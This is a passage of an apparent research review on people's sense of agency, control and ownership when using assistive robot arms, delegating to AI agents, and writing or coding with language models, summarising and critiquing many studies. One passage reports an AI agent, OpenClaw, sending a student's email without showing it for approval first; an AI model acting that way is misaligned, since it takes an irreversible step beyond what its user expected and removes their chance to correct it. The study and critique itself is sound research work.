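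Robot users can care more about convenience than success. In Douglas and colleagues' simulated kitchen, people worked in pairs and generally preferred full automation, the highest of the three levels of assistance. It took the least effort, and pairs that succeeded with it finished in about two and a half minutes, compared with seven at the middle level. The level closest to teleoperation was hardly usable, as only 2 of the 15 pairs completed the task with it.

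Twelve pairs (80 per cent) completed the task at the middle level, shared autonomy, and 10 (66.7 per cent) completed it with full automation. This difference was far from statistically significant, and feelings of agency did not differ significantly between the two levels either. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that shared autonomy was better than full automation on either measure.

The two levels also used different inputs. With full automation, people chose their food and drink by brain signals alone, which the software classified correctly only 59 per cent of the time in tests. At the middle level, people first selected an object by looking at it, which limited the effect of a misread brain signal. Douglas and colleagues acknowledge that the gap in success might have been different if people had also used their eyes to choose under full automation.

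No pair ran out of time with full automation, so the five pairs that failed must have received something they had not been assigned. The participants had little reason to mind, because the meal was simulated and the researchers had picked it for them. Someone who was hungry and wanted the pasta might have judged full automation more harshly. Even the participants in this study asked for more feedback and a way to intervene.

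### An expert who preferred to steer

Zhou and colleagues also tested their system at home with a 40-year-old man who had quadriplegia from a spinal cord injury 20 years earlier. He used his remaining shoulder movement to operate large joysticks and buttons. He regularly took part in research on robot arms and rated his experience with both joysticks and robots at 7 out of 7.

In simulation, shared autonomy raised his success rate by 8.3 per cent and cut his times by 16.9 per cent. On the real arm, it made him 15.5 per cent faster but did not change his success rate. Yet he ranked teleoperation first in both settings. The table compares his workload scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, with the averages for the participants without disabilities.

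| Workload | Teleoperation | Takeover | Fixed at 0.5 | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated arm, 14 participants | 49.0 | 32.2 | 53.1 | 31.1 |
| Simulated arm, expert | 39.2 | 25.0 | 68.3 | 28.3 |
| Real arm, 13 participants | 53.8 | 36.2 | 38.5 | 41.2 |
| Real arm, expert | 27.5 | 36.7 | 44.2 | 40.0 |

On the real arm, he may have preferred teleoperation because he found it less tiring than any kind of help. In simulation, he also preferred teleoperation, even though he reported less workload with both the takeover and agreement rules. The simulation is therefore better evidence that he valued steering for some reason other than ease.

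Zhou and colleagues attribute his ratings to his unusual expertise. Teleoperating the real arm took him about half as much effort as it took the other participants. They also gave him no training with shared autonomy and did not tell him which mode was active. He was comparing a skill he had mastered with three unfamiliar systems whose behavior he had to work out as he used them. Zhou and colleagues suggest testing whether practice with shared autonomy would reduce the workload for people like him.

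Experts may also have less to gain from help. In another of their simulations, an expert user succeeded in 98.8 per cent of trials by teleoperation and in 92.6 to 97.4 per cent with help. Help cut the average time of successful trials from 46 seconds to between 11 and 13, but for some experts the time saved might not make up for having to watch what the software does.

This explanation is plausible, but it is based on one person. He differed from the other participants in his disability, his controller and his surroundings as well as his skill. To separate the effects of these differences, researchers would need to test beginners with quadriplegia and experts without it.

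### When both kinds of help work equally well

If two kinds of help perform equally well, the choice between them should depend more on what people value. Kalliokoski, Center and colleagues (2025), in *Sharing but Not Caring*, set out to compare performance and workload, but ended up close to this situation. Participants wore a virtual-reality headset and guided a simulated robot through a forest, avoiding pools of toxic waste that the robot could not detect. Their commands took effect after a one-second delay, as they might with a distant robot.

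Every participant used two kinds of help. With switching, the robot drove itself until the user pressed a button and took over the steering completely. With shared control, the robot always drove, but the user could shift its planned path to the left or right. The researchers designed this version because participants in an earlier study had complained of "fighting against the robot", which returned to its own path as soon as they stopped correcting it.

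Twenty people completed the first experiment. Another 20 completed the second, in which they also had to report animals they saw along the way.

| Average result | Switching | Shared control |
|---|---|---|
| Time, first experiment | 287 s | 283 s |
| Time, second experiment | 335 s | 324 s |
| Workload, first experiment | 50.9 | 48.5 |
| Workload, second experiment | 50.3 | 50.6 |
| Rated control, first experiment | 5.1 | 5.3 |
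| Rated control, second experiment | 5.65 | 5.45 |
| People who preferred it, first experiment | 11 | 9 |
| People who preferred it, second experiment | 10 | 10 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. For time, workload and rated control, a Bayesian analysis favoured no difference by at least about four to one. The researchers made people pick one, so the even split in preferences could mean that people had no strong opinion and chose more or less at random.

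Participants' comments suggest that the even split came from two groups with opposite preferences rather than from people having no preference. People who preferred switching often mentioned feeling more in control, while those who preferred shared control mentioned that it took less effort. In the second experiment, the researchers tried to predict people's choices with a questionnaire about how much control they believe they have over what happens to them, but the two groups had similar scores.

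Neither kind of help required people to steer the whole way, so the experiments can't show how many would have chosen to do without help. Both kinds also let people intervene at any time, which may be why the ratings of control were so similar even though only switching handed the steering over to them.

### When the user chooses the worse option

A user's preferred goal may not be the best one. For example, she might steer the gripper towards a glass that it can't hold securely. If the software simply helps her reach that glass, the gripper may drop it. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017), Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues tested a robot that tried to guide people towards a better goal but gave way if they insisted on their own.

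The software estimates the user's adaptability, which is the probability that she will switch to the robot's goal once she sees where it is heading. If the robot moves towards the bottle on the right and she keeps pushing left, the estimate falls and the robot soon follows her. If she starts to push right, the estimate rises and the robot continues.

The software weighs the value of the better goal against a penalty for disagreeing with the user. In the experiment, the better goal was worth 11 points and the other 10, and each step of obvious disagreement carried a penalty of 0.32. A little over three such steps would cancel the better goal's one-point advantage, which favored giving up quickly on a stubborn user.

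In the experiment, 51 people in three groups used a joystick to clear two bottles from a table three times. Each person said which bottle they wanted to pick up first, and the researchers then made the other one the better goal. One group had the adaptive robot, another had a robot that followed the user's choice, and the third had a robot that always went for the better bottle.

Of the 17 people whose robot always followed their choice, 15 stuck to their original bottle on every trial. With the adaptive robot, 9 of 16 people were steering towards the better bottle by the last trial. The adaptive robot's group rated their trust in it at 3.94 out of 5 on average, significantly higher than the group whose robot ignored them and not significantly lower than the group whose robot always followed them.

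Nikolaidis and colleagues conclude that a robot can improve results by guiding people away from their first choice while keeping their trust high. The experiment supports this for choices that people don't care much about, since the bottles stood in symmetrical positions and participants had no stake in which one went first. Someone reaching for her favourite cup may be less willing to switch to one that is easier to grip.

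The comparison of trust has another weakness. The researchers told the groups with the adaptive and obedient robots that the robot had "a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs. They don't report giving this warning to the group whose robot always went for the better bottle. If that group expected the robot to obey, surprise could explain some of their lower trust. Nobody compared the three robots directly, and the questionnaire did not ask how much control people felt they had.

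Even so, the experiment shows why developers shouldn't rely on preferences alone. A user may prefer a goal, or a level of help, because she doesn't yet know how the alternatives would turn out. Nikolaidis and colleagues had the robot demonstrate another option and then let the user decide. This works less well when a mistake is dangerous, because the robot will eventually follow a user who insists on making one.

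### What predicts a preference for control

People are more likely to prefer control when the help is unreliable or of little benefit. The best evidence is the change in the fixed rule's popularity between the simulation, where it failed to help, and the real arm, where it succeeded. Nearly the same people ranked it both times, but the tasks also differed, so reliability may not be the only reason for the change. The satisfaction scores in Kim and colleagues' study also suggest that people react badly to a robot's errors, but different people used each mode.

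People probably want more help with difficult tasks because help can improve the result more. None of these studies varied difficulty while holding that improvement constant, so difficulty might have no influence of its own. If so, an expert and a beginner should want different amounts of help with reaching the same cup, because only the beginner finds it difficult.

People may therefore want more control as they become more skilled. Apart from the man with quadriplegia, the main evidence for this comes from the uninjured participants who turned the help down for their second task, after some practice. If so, experiments that last an hour or two will overestimate how much help people want in the long run, because most participants are beginners. People with a degenerative condition could instead need more help each year. This is one reason Gopinath and colleagues want users to be able to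 adjust the help themselves.

Little evidence suggests that disability itself makes people prefer control. The participants with spinal cord injuries who could adjust how much help they got asked for more of it, and those the robot fed had no clear preference. In the feeding study, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that people with milder impairments had higher expectations of the robot's performance. A person's remaining movement and how well the controller suits it may matter more than whether they have a disability.

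The samples are too small to settle which level of assistance users prefer. In these studies, only 15 people with motor impairments tried more than one level of help in person: four who tuned their own settings, ten whom the robot fed, and the man with quadriplegia. Kim and colleagues' ten participants had three weeks to get used to the arm, but each learned only one way of controlling it. No study let disabled users live with several levels of help and checked a month later which one they were still using.

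## Giving instructions to a machine that acts on its own

Suppose the woman with the robot arm puts the joystick aside and says "bring me my cup". She no longer controls how the gripper moves, but she still controls the goal, since the arm would fetch a book if she asked for one. She can also set rules, such as keeping the cup level. She can keep a veto by stopping the arm or having it wait for her approval before it lifts anything.

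After giving a spoken instruction, she can't predict each movement of the gripper, so the comparator model gives little reason to expect her to feel that she fetched the cup. The inferential account gives more reason to expect that feeling, because she thought of the cup before it arrived, though knowing that the arm did the work may weaken it.

*Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* (2026) argues that researchers have concentrated on movements and their outcomes, and proposes adding a level for decisions. Kumar and Srinivasan (2014) had already separated control over a goal from control over movement in *Naturalizing Sense of Agency with a Hierarchical Event-Control Approach*. Their participants partly controlled one of several agents competing for the same goal, then said which one was theirs and how much they had controlled it. The results suggested a hierarchy, with control over the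 goal above control over the movement. But the participants were still steering an agent, whereas someone who gives an instruction leaves the movement to the machine.

### One person prompts another

The closest precedent comes from experiments with two people. Pfister, Obhi and colleagues (2014), in *Action and perception in social contexts*, tested 28 people in pairs. The leader pressed a key whenever they chose, and a tone followed 100 to 600 milliseconds later. The follower pressed a key as soon as they heard the tone. One of them then estimated either the delay between the leader's press and the tone or the delay between the tone and the follower's press. The partners swapped roles halfway through.

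Both people judged the same events, so the researchers measured binding as how much shorter the leader's estimates were than the follower's. Leaders gave shorter estimates for both delays. This suggests they perceived the other person's key press as an effect of their own action, much like the tone.

In a second experiment, with 24 people, the follower's press produced another tone. Leaders again gave shorter estimates than followers for the first two delays, but the two groups did not differ on the delay before the final tone. Pfister and colleagues took this to mean that neither person showed binding for the final outcome. But comparing the two people can't reveal binding that they share, and the follower had just caused the tone by pressing a key, which is the usual way to produce binding.

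The evidence that leaders bind to the follower's press is also modest. Leaders gave significantly shorter estimates overall in both experiments (p = 0.010 in each), but three of the four differences for individual delays were significant only on a one-tailed test. Leaders also chose when to act, while followers had to react quickly, and this difference alone could have changed how long the delays seemed.

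### A computer takes the follower's place

Didion, Garaialde and Coyle replaced the follower with a computer in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*. They recruited 36 people online and analysed data from 35. Each trial of their first study went as follows:

1. The participant pressed a key.
2. A beep sounded 200 to 700 milliseconds later.
3. After another 300 to 700 milliseconds, a synthetic voice said "up", "down", "left" or "right".
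4. After a further 200 to 700 milliseconds, a square on the screen moved in that direction.
5. The participant estimated one of the three delays, knowing in advance which one it would be.

In half the trials, participants gave a specific command by pressing an arrow key, and the voice named the same direction. In the other half, they pressed the space bar, and the computer picked a direction at random. Each participant completed 120 trials, after 40 practice trials in which the computer showed them the true delay.

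Participants judged the delay between their key press and the beep to be relatively short, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of binding. The delay between the beep and the voice showed no clear effect, and participants judged the delay between the voice and the movement to be relatively long. Choosing the direction did not affect any of these judgments.

The beep served no purpose in the task, and participants had no reason to care where the square went. For the second study, the researchers removed the beep and turned the square into a ghost that won or lost 10 points depending on whether it moved left or right. They recruited 50 people and analysed data from 47. The voice now responded directly to the key press 300 to 700 milliseconds later, and the ghost moved 200 to 600 milliseconds after the voice.

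After the researchers adjusted for the length of the delays, participants' estimates of the time between key press and voice averaged 42 milliseconds below zero (p = 0.006). Their estimates of the time between voice and movement averaged 31 milliseconds above zero, which was not quite significant (p = 0.059). Whether the participant had chosen the direction again made no difference. Didion and colleagues conclude that people felt agency over the computer's immediate response to their command, but not over the final outcome.

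This conclusion depends on what "zero" means. People tend to underestimate long delays more than short ones, so the researchers calculated the error they would expect for each length of delay and analysed how far the actual errors differed from it. Zero was therefore roughly the average error in the experiment. Suppose people underestimated the first study's three delays by 100, 60 and 20 milliseconds. Relative to the average underestimate of 60, the errors would be −40, 0 and +40. These would look like binding, no effect and the opposite of binding, even though people had underestimated all three delays.

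The researchers say that the unadjusted errors showed a similar pattern, but they ran no baseline trials in which the computer spoke and the ghost moved without a key press. Their results are good evidence that people bound their command to the computer's response more closely than that response to the outcome. The results are weaker evidence that people felt no agency over the outcome, particularly since no participant estimated the full interval between their key press and the ghost's movement.

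### Taking credit for a specific command

In the second study, participants also rated from 0 to 4 how much they had caused the ghost to move in the last round. They mostly said they had caused the movement when they had chosen the direction and won points, and mostly said they had not when the computer had chosen the direction. Yet in both cases the ghost moved only because they had pressed a key. They seem to have understood "causing the movement" as deciding where the ghost would go.

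Participants' ratings of control stayed low even when the computer happened to pick the winning direction, whereas in many of the experiments on assistance a good result raised them. A good result may raise the judgement of agency only if people can see a link between the result and a choice they made.

Didion and colleagues say that people judged themselves to be the cause when their command was specific and the outcome meaningful. The ratings support only the claim about specific commands. Participants in the first study, where the outcome was a meaningless square, gave no ratings, so we can't tell whether the points made any difference. Participants who could choose went for the points in 99 per cent of trials, which left too few bad results to show whether people still see themselves as the cause when a specific command turns out badly.

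A key press is also a poor stand-in for an instruction to an AI system. The computer carried out every specific command exactly and within about two seconds, with nothing to interpret or plan. An AI agent might turn a vague request into dozens of steps and finish an hour later with a result the user did not foresee. Researchers could not measure binding over such a delay. *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022) states that changes in the sense of agency no longer affect time estimates when more than about four seconds separate an action from its consequence. For most instructions to AI agents, researchers will have to rely on people's own reports.

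### Who decides what the robot does

Yang, Patel and colleagues relied on such reports in *Preserving Sense of Agency*. They showed 21 people a short video of a household robot and then described four versions of it:

- **Fully autonomous.** It carries out the user's commands and can also start chores by itself.
- **Programmed by the user.** It learns from the user's demonstrations and then acts alone, but the user can take over with a controller.
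- **Steered by a third party.** A professional operator controls it remotely to do chores that the user has scheduled.
- **Steered by the user.** The user controls all its movements remotely.

Participants rated each version on six questions about matters such as control, free will and responsibility, using a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers then fitted a regression to the average ratings. Leaving aside a term for trust, it predicts:

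rating = 3.365 − 0.865 × *A* − 1.996 × *T* + 0.980 × *A* × *T*

Here *A* is 1 if the robot acts autonomously and 0 if someone steers it. *T* is 1 if a third party programs or steers it and 0 if the user does. For the fully autonomous robot, the third party is the manufacturer who wrote its program.

| Robot | *A* | *T* | Calculation | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steered by the user | 0 | 0 | 3.365 | 3.4 |
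| Programmed by the user | 1 | 0 | 3.365 − 0.865 | 2.5 |
| Fully autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3.365 − 0.865 − 1.996 + 0.980 | 1.5 |
| Steered by a third party | 0 | 1 | 3.365 − 1.996 | 1.4 |

The predicted rating falls by about 0.9 if the user programs the robot instead of steering it, and by 2.0 if she hands the controller to an operator. Because of the last term, the two losses don't simply add up. Once a third party is in charge, making the robot autonomous changes the rating by only −0.865 + 0.980, or about +0.1. Someone who has already given up deciding what the robot does seems to lose nothing more when a program replaces the operator.

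This explains why a third party reduces the sense of agency more than autonomy does. A user who programs the robot gives up control of its movements but keeps control of its goals and rules. With a remote operator, she also gives up most of the decisions about how to do the job, and she lets a stranger into her home. Trust offset much of this loss. Among people who trusted the third party, the model's estimate for the operator-steered robot was 1.25 points higher, at 2.6, about level with the robot the user programmed.

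Yang and colleagues argue that their findings count against the idea that users must lose control as a robot becomes more autonomous. But the findings still support a weaker version of that idea, since autonomy lowered the predicted rating to 2.5, below the midpoint of the scale, even when the user wrote the program. That drop was less than half of what people lost to a remote operator, so designers of autonomous robots can preserve some of users' sense of agency by letting them decide what the robot does.

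It's less certain that writing the program helped. The user could take over from the robot she had programmed, whereas the autonomous robot was described as one that might start chores unasked, with no mention of a takeover option. The one-point difference between them could come from the option to take over, or from dislike of a robot that acts on its own initiative. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have to describe a user-programmed robot without a takeover button, or a manufacturer's robot with one.

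The participants also never used a robot. They imagined teaching one by demonstration, and presumably imagined succeeding. Someone whose robot had learned to put the cup in the wrong place might feel no more in control of it than of one programmed by its manufacturer. Eighteen of the 21 participants were women, all were between 18 and 34, and the researchers recruited them at one American university. Older people and people with disabilities, the most likely users of such robots, might answer differently.

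### Riskier tasks and the wish for a veto

The same participants ranked the four robots for several household tasks. The researchers excluded two tasks from the analysis because people found them confusing.

| Task | Usual ranking |
|---|---|
| Watering plants, fetching the mail | Autonomous or user-programmed robot first |
| Feeding the dog, playing board games with an ill mother | User-steered robot first, with mixed views on second place |
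| Making a snack for a child with allergies, fetching medicine after surgery | User-steered robot first, fully autonomous robot last |

People wanted more involvement in tasks they rated as riskier. They also wanted more involvement when the helper was a robot than when it was a person. But risk does not explain all the rankings. For the tasks involving the dog and the mother, some people preferred a remote operator to any autonomous robot because they wanted a human involved. One compared using an operator to hiring a pet sitter. About a fifth of participants said they distrusted third parties, and everyone in that group ranked the robot they had programmed above the operator.

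The strong preference for steering in high-risk tasks may fade with experience. In a study by Zhou and colleagues, people steering a real robot arm without help succeeded in only about a third of trials. Someone who had tried to make an allergen-free snack that way might decide that steering the robot herself was more dangerous than letting it act on its own. Some participants ranked the user-steered robot lower because they doubted they could control it well.

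Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, studied people's preferences after they had used an AI agent. Twenty computer science students gave five everyday tasks to OpenClaw, which can read files, run commands and send messages. After each task they rated, among other things, how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

| Task | Success (1 to 5) | Trust (1 to 5) | Wish for approval (1 to 5) |
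|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommend an internship | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan two days | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The agent sent the email without showing it to the student first, and all 20 students mentioned this as a risk. The researchers considered the assignment a higher-stakes task, but there the agent only identified the right file, so the student could still check it. Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for being unhappy that an agent acted without permission, even if it did the job well. One student who had told the agent to send the email still thought it should have paused for a review.

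The email was also the least successful task, so some of the students' unease may have been about its quality. And because it differed from the assignment in several ways, the comparison can't show whether people minded most that the email was irreversible, that another person would see it, or that they had no preview. But as in the household rankings, people readily hand over a task if they can still correct the result, and otherwise want the final say. The woman with the arm might let it choose its own path to the cup but insist on approving which medicine bottle it opens.

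### Responsibility for what the machine does

If people can judge that they caused an outcome without feeling that they did, they may take responsibility for an instruction only when they stop to think about it. Experiments with real electric shocks make this concern more serious.

Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018), in *Only giving orders?*, had women take turns as commander, agent and victim. The commander ordered the agent to press a key that did or did not give the victim a painful shock, and each shock earned both of them 0.05 euros. Commanders rated their responsibility at about 82 per cent, not significantly below the 89 per cent they reported when they freely pressed the key themselves. But they estimated the delay between the agent's key press and a tone at 477 milliseconds when they had given the order and 475 when they had only watched, so giving the order apparently produced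 no additional binding.

Those commanders spoke their orders and judged the timing of someone else's key press. In a second experiment, commanders pressed a key to send the order and judged the delay from their own press. They rated their responsibility at 90 per cent when the agent had to obey, 64 per cent when the computer scrambled their orders at random, and 42 per cent when the agent could ignore them. These ratings followed the commanders' actual control, but their time estimates did not differ significantly between the three conditions. However, the delays included the agent's reaction time and varied a good deal, so a small difference in binding would have been hard to detect.

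People may even feel more responsible when a machine, rather than a person, carries out their orders. In 2022, Caspar and colleagues had 48 people send orders to a human or to a simple mechanical robot that pressed the button. People rated their responsibility at 86 per cent when they commanded the robot, 76 per cent when they commanded a human and 56 per cent when they passed on the experimenter's order to a human. Time estimates again showed no difference, though only 28 people's were usable. The stronger sense of responsibility did not change what people did either, as they ordered between 22 and 23 shocks in 60 trials whether a human or the robot carried them out. People had nobody else to blame when they commanded the robot because it had no choices to make. They might find it easier to blame an AI agent that chooses its own methods.

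People seem to behave less honestly when they can leave the method to a machine. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid 597 people according to the numbers they reported for ten die rolls that only they could see. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Among those who had a machine report for them, about 75 per cent were honest when they had to write a rule for each number on the die, 50 per cent when they chose example data to train the machine, and 15 per cent when they set a goal on a dial running from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

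The last figure overstates the difference because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so someone who turned it at random would have looked honest about 14 per cent of the time. But the main results held when the researchers analysed the reported numbers instead. They think vague instructions make cheating easier because people don't have to spell out what they want the machine to do. This would fit the ghost experiment, in which people disowned the movement if they had not chosen its direction. But Köbis and colleagues measured behaviour, not whether people felt responsible for it.

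A weak feeling of agency doesn't excuse anyone. A person who turns the dial to "maximize profit" has made a choice, even if she hardly feels that she caused the false reports. Didion and colleagues suggest that designers add "friction" so that people stop and consider their responsibility when they instruct a computer, but they did not test such a design. An agent that showed the email and asked for approval would make people pause and give the students the veto they wanted. This would work only if people read the email before approving it.

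## Writing, creating and programming with language models

Suppose the woman with the robot arm asks a language model for a letter complaining to a company that has kept her waiting six weeks for a wheelchair repair, and she gets 300 words in a few seconds. When she reached for her cup, she knew what she wanted before she touched the joystick, and anyone watching could tell whether she got it. Her goal for the letter is less clear, because many different letters would do and she may not know how angry she wants to sound until she has read a draft and disliked it.

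Theories of agency based on movement don't fit writing with a language model well. If a customer asks a model to write a complaint and predicts nothing about the wording, a comparator has little to check the text against. The inferential account requires a thought to come before the event it seems to cause, but she may first think of asking for compensation when she reads the demand on the screen. There is also no equivalent of α, the division of control between person and machine, because the model may write every word of a complaint whose facts all come from her.

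When a woman writes a letter with a language model's help, researchers usually ask about her control over the process (how far she can direct the writing as it proceeds) and her ownership of the product (how much she feels the letter is hers). Some also ask about authorship, her willingness to claim the letter publicly. Agency in a wider sense concerns her life rather than the letter. For example, with the model's help she may feel able to challenge a company she would otherwise have left alone.

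Whether people feel they own a text can differ from whom they name as its author. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) describes an experiment in which an AI wrote people's postcards for them. They felt little ownership of the messages, yet they did not name the AI as the author.

### Better output and lower motivation

Wu and colleagues (2025, *Scientific Reports*) ran four experiments with more than 3,500 people, who wrote texts such as emails, Facebook posts and performance reviews. According to Fortune (2025), some participants used ChatGPT for a first task and then did a second without it. The researchers compared them with people who worked unaided.

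*Research*, the researchers' own summary, reprinted by the American Association for Physician Leadership, reports that AI improved the first task. Performance reviews were longer, more analytical and more helpful in tone, and emails were warmer, though a long, helpful-sounding review can still misjudge the employee. People also felt less in control while working with the AI. When they went back to working alone, their sense of control recovered, but their intrinsic motivation fell by 11 per cent on average and their boredom rose by 20 per cent.

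Motivation was lower on the second task, when people had control again. The researchers suggest that losing control undermines motivation, but contrast, which they also mention, fits this timing better. Writing an email by hand is duller if a machine has just done the hard part of the last one.

The effect of AI on people's sense of ownership depends partly on how they use it. Yidan Yin and colleagues had about 270 professionals write something typical of their jobs without AI, by working on their own ideas with an AI, or by copying and pasting its answer. Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* reports that copying and pasting reduced ownership by nearly 20 per cent compared with writing without AI, and reduced confidence and the sense that the work was meaningful by nearly 10 per cent. People who worked with the AI on their own ideas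 scored about the same as those who wrote without it.

The people who pasted also enjoyed the first task more and were more satisfied with the result, by up to 29 per cent. Anyone judging by satisfaction at that point would have recommended the kind of use that most reduced their sense of ownership. After the second task, their satisfaction was 21 per cent lower than that of people who had done the writing themselves both times. But the researchers had told them to paste, and someone who chooses to paste a routine email may not have expected to feel ownership of it.

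Mei, Brewis and colleagues found the same trade-off in creative writing. In their study of 225 people, students who used ChatGPT produced more creative writing than a control group but had a worse experience producing it.

### Who supplies the idea

A writer can hand over the wording to AI while keeping control of the idea, or hand over both. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (Hosanagar and Ahn, 2026) distinguished these cases in an experiment with 285 students. On the first day, each student wrote a 1,000-word story without AI. On the second day, they each wrote another with ChatGPT 3.5 under one of three randomly assigned sets of rules.

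| Design | Idea and outline | Drafting and editing |
|---|---|---|
| Human Confirmation | AI; the student only approves | AI; the student only approves |
| Human Creativity | Student | AI; the student only approves |
| Copilot | Student and AI together | Student and AI together |

Students who only approved the AI's work (the Human Confirmation group) fared worst on story quality. Four raters scored each story from 1 to 7, and relative to the first day, this group's overall quality changed by 0.43 points less favourably than the Copilot group's. The difference from the Human Creativity group was smaller, at 0.27 points, and not quite statistically significant. Completion times were similar in all three groups, so leaving the idea to the AI saved no detectable time.

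The students whose only role was to approve also rated the process as less flexible than they had on the first day (4.31 out of 7, down from 5.10). This drop was not significantly larger than in the other groups, so the evidence on satisfaction is weaker than the evidence on quality. In later essays, these students expressed less pride in their stories and a weaker sense of partnership with the AI. It made little difference whether the other students had contributed at the start or throughout.

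Stories in the Human Confirmation group resembled one another more than those in either other group, because the AI had nudged different students towards similar plots. Students could not have noticed this drawback by reading only their own stories.

Students in the Human Confirmation group were not allowed to offer ideas, a stricter rule than in ordinary use. The study used ChatGPT 3.5, which is far behind current models, and these might write better stories without human ideas. If so, letting the AI supply the idea would no longer lower quality, and the main argument against it would be the student's own experience. Hosanagar and Ahn expect the differences in satisfaction to persist as AI improves because people want to exercise judgement, but they tested only one model.

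Keeping control over every sentence does not guarantee ownership. *Who Owns the Text?* (Zhang, Bu and Dhillon, 2026) reports an online experiment in which 176 people used an editor designed to leave them in charge. The AI suggested text only when asked, and at most one sentence at a time. Each suggestion appeared in grey, and people could ignore it, accept it or edit it afterwards.

Each person wrote an email without AI, a proposal with ordinary AI suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from an AI given the persona of a writing coach called Emma. Compared with the email, ownership was about 1.0 point lower for the proposal and 0.85 points lower for the cover letter on a seven-point scale. Workload fell by about 0.9 points. Quality was broadly similar, though slightly lower with the ordinary suggestions.

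Because the kind of help always varied with the kind of text, some of the drop may only reflect that people feel an email is more their own than a formal proposal. Another comparison avoids this problem. For a random half of the participants, the AI imitated a sample of their earlier writing. Their ownership was about 0.43 points higher, even though they also used more of the AI's words, by about five percentage points. Ownership therefore does not seem to depend only on how much of the writing people do themselves.

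In *From Use to Oversight* (2026), a study of writing assistants, participants felt in control when they could write their own text and choose whether to take suggestions. They felt less ownership when the result didn't reflect their style or make them proud. Effort can also increase ownership. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts* found that interfaces designed to get people to write longer prompts can raise ownership, and cites earlier work in which people felt more ownership when they inserted the AI's suggestions by hand than when the software did it.

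Beliefs about who did the work may matter even when people have lost no control to an AI. In an experiment that Brookings describes, people saw identical advertising slogans without using an AI themselves. Those who thought an AI had written the slogans found the task less meaningful and put less effort into it.

### Showing the model's assumptions first

A short prompt leaves most decisions to the model, and the user discovers them only in the finished picture or story. *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* presents a tool that shows these decisions beforehand. If someone asks for a cat hosting a party for a bunny, the tool draws a graph with solid borders around the cat and the bunny, which the user mentioned, and a dashed border around a patio, which the model assumed. The user can change any of these, along with attributes of the whole scene such as lighting and camera angle. The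 tool also presents questions with three to five possible answers and a "You Decide" button, then shows the rewritten prompt for approval.

Eight people who worked at the researchers' institution, most of them in AI research and engineering, used the system for 30 minutes. They then rated its effect from 1 (diminished) to 5 (augmented), with 3 meaning no change, and compared each feature with the AI tools they normally used.

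| Feature | Agency | Ownership | More agency than with usual tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying questions | 3.66 | 3.34 | 8 of 8 people |
| Rewritten prompt | 3.84 | 3.53 | 6 of 7 |
| Graph of assumptions | 3.75 | 3.46 | 4 of 6 |
| Scene attributes | 3.29 | 3.29 | 4 of 6 |

The clarifying questions were the only feature that everyone thought gave them more agency than their usual tools. This fits the experiment in which people took credit for a ghost's movement only if they had chosen its direction, since each question turns part of a vague request into a specific choice. Participants disagreed about the graph. One said it made them confident that the scene matched what they had pictured, while another found it hard to use and unlike their own way of thinking.

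Participants disagreed even more about ownership. Half felt strongly that the results were theirs, but one of the others said that after picking from the tool's options at every step, they no longer knew if the result was what they had originally wanted. When a tool asks questions with ready-made answers, the user picks the answers, but the tool determines which decisions there are to make.

The researchers did not score the pictures, stories or videos, so nobody knows whether they got better. Participants also did not do the same task with an ordinary tool, but compared the new one with their memories of others. They gave their ratings shortly after a demonstration and may have been generous because the researchers were colleagues. The ratings are a good reason to test clarifying questions in a larger experiment that also measures quality.

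### Coding agents

Success is easier to measure in programming than in fiction because a program either meets its requirements or doesn't. In *Code with Me or for Me?*, Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) gave 20 students realistic programming problems that existing agents had failed to solve alone. Each student worked for 40 minutes with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code and answers questions, and for 40 minutes with OpenHands, an agent that edits files and runs programs by itself. The students produced correct solutions 35 per cent more often with OpenHands and spent about half as much of their own time. They also found the work less demanding, but they had trouble understanding what the agent had done.

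Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, measured that understanding directly. They had 54 computer science students build a small web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe, with one of two randomly assigned assistants. One group used an agent that edited their files, and the other used a chatbot that gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so those students had to write or adapt the code themselves. Afterwards, all the students answered 12 questions about their own code without looking at it, then added three features to the game using only the chatbot.

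Students with the agent built the first version faster and more accurately, but did much worse on questions about their code. When they had to extend the game without the agent, they did only slightly better than the other group, even though they had started from better code. Novices with the agent also produced websites as accurate as those of experts, so a teacher who looked only at the result could not have told novices from experts. Their answers to the questions did show a difference, because students with stronger backgrounds still understood their code better.

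After adjusting for the accuracy of the first version, Balepur and colleagues also report that the agent group did worse at extending the game. This comparison could mislead, because a chatbot user whose first version was as accurate as a typical agent user's was probably an unusually good programmer, and adjusting for a short skills quiz may not have removed that difference. The loss of understanding doesn't depend on adjusting for the first version's accuracy.

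Students preferred the agent because it was quick and easy to use, even though they knew they understood less with it. Of the students who had it, those who pasted in the instructions and automatically accepted every edit understood the least. They also had less control than the finished game suggested, since people who can't say what a change to their code would do will struggle to redirect the project.

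Reading AI-written code seems to help people feel that it is theirs. In *Is This Code Mine?* (2026), 33 students had agents write both the specification and the code for a course project. Their ratings of ownership covered the whole scale, and those who had read more of the code felt more ownership (a correlation of 0.43). It is unclear which causes which, since people may read more of the code when it already feels like theirs. Students who were more accepting of coding agents in general also felt more ownership (0.50). Five students said the code reflected their ideas but was not theirs, and four would have put a project in their portfolio even though they didn't feel it was theirs.

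### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

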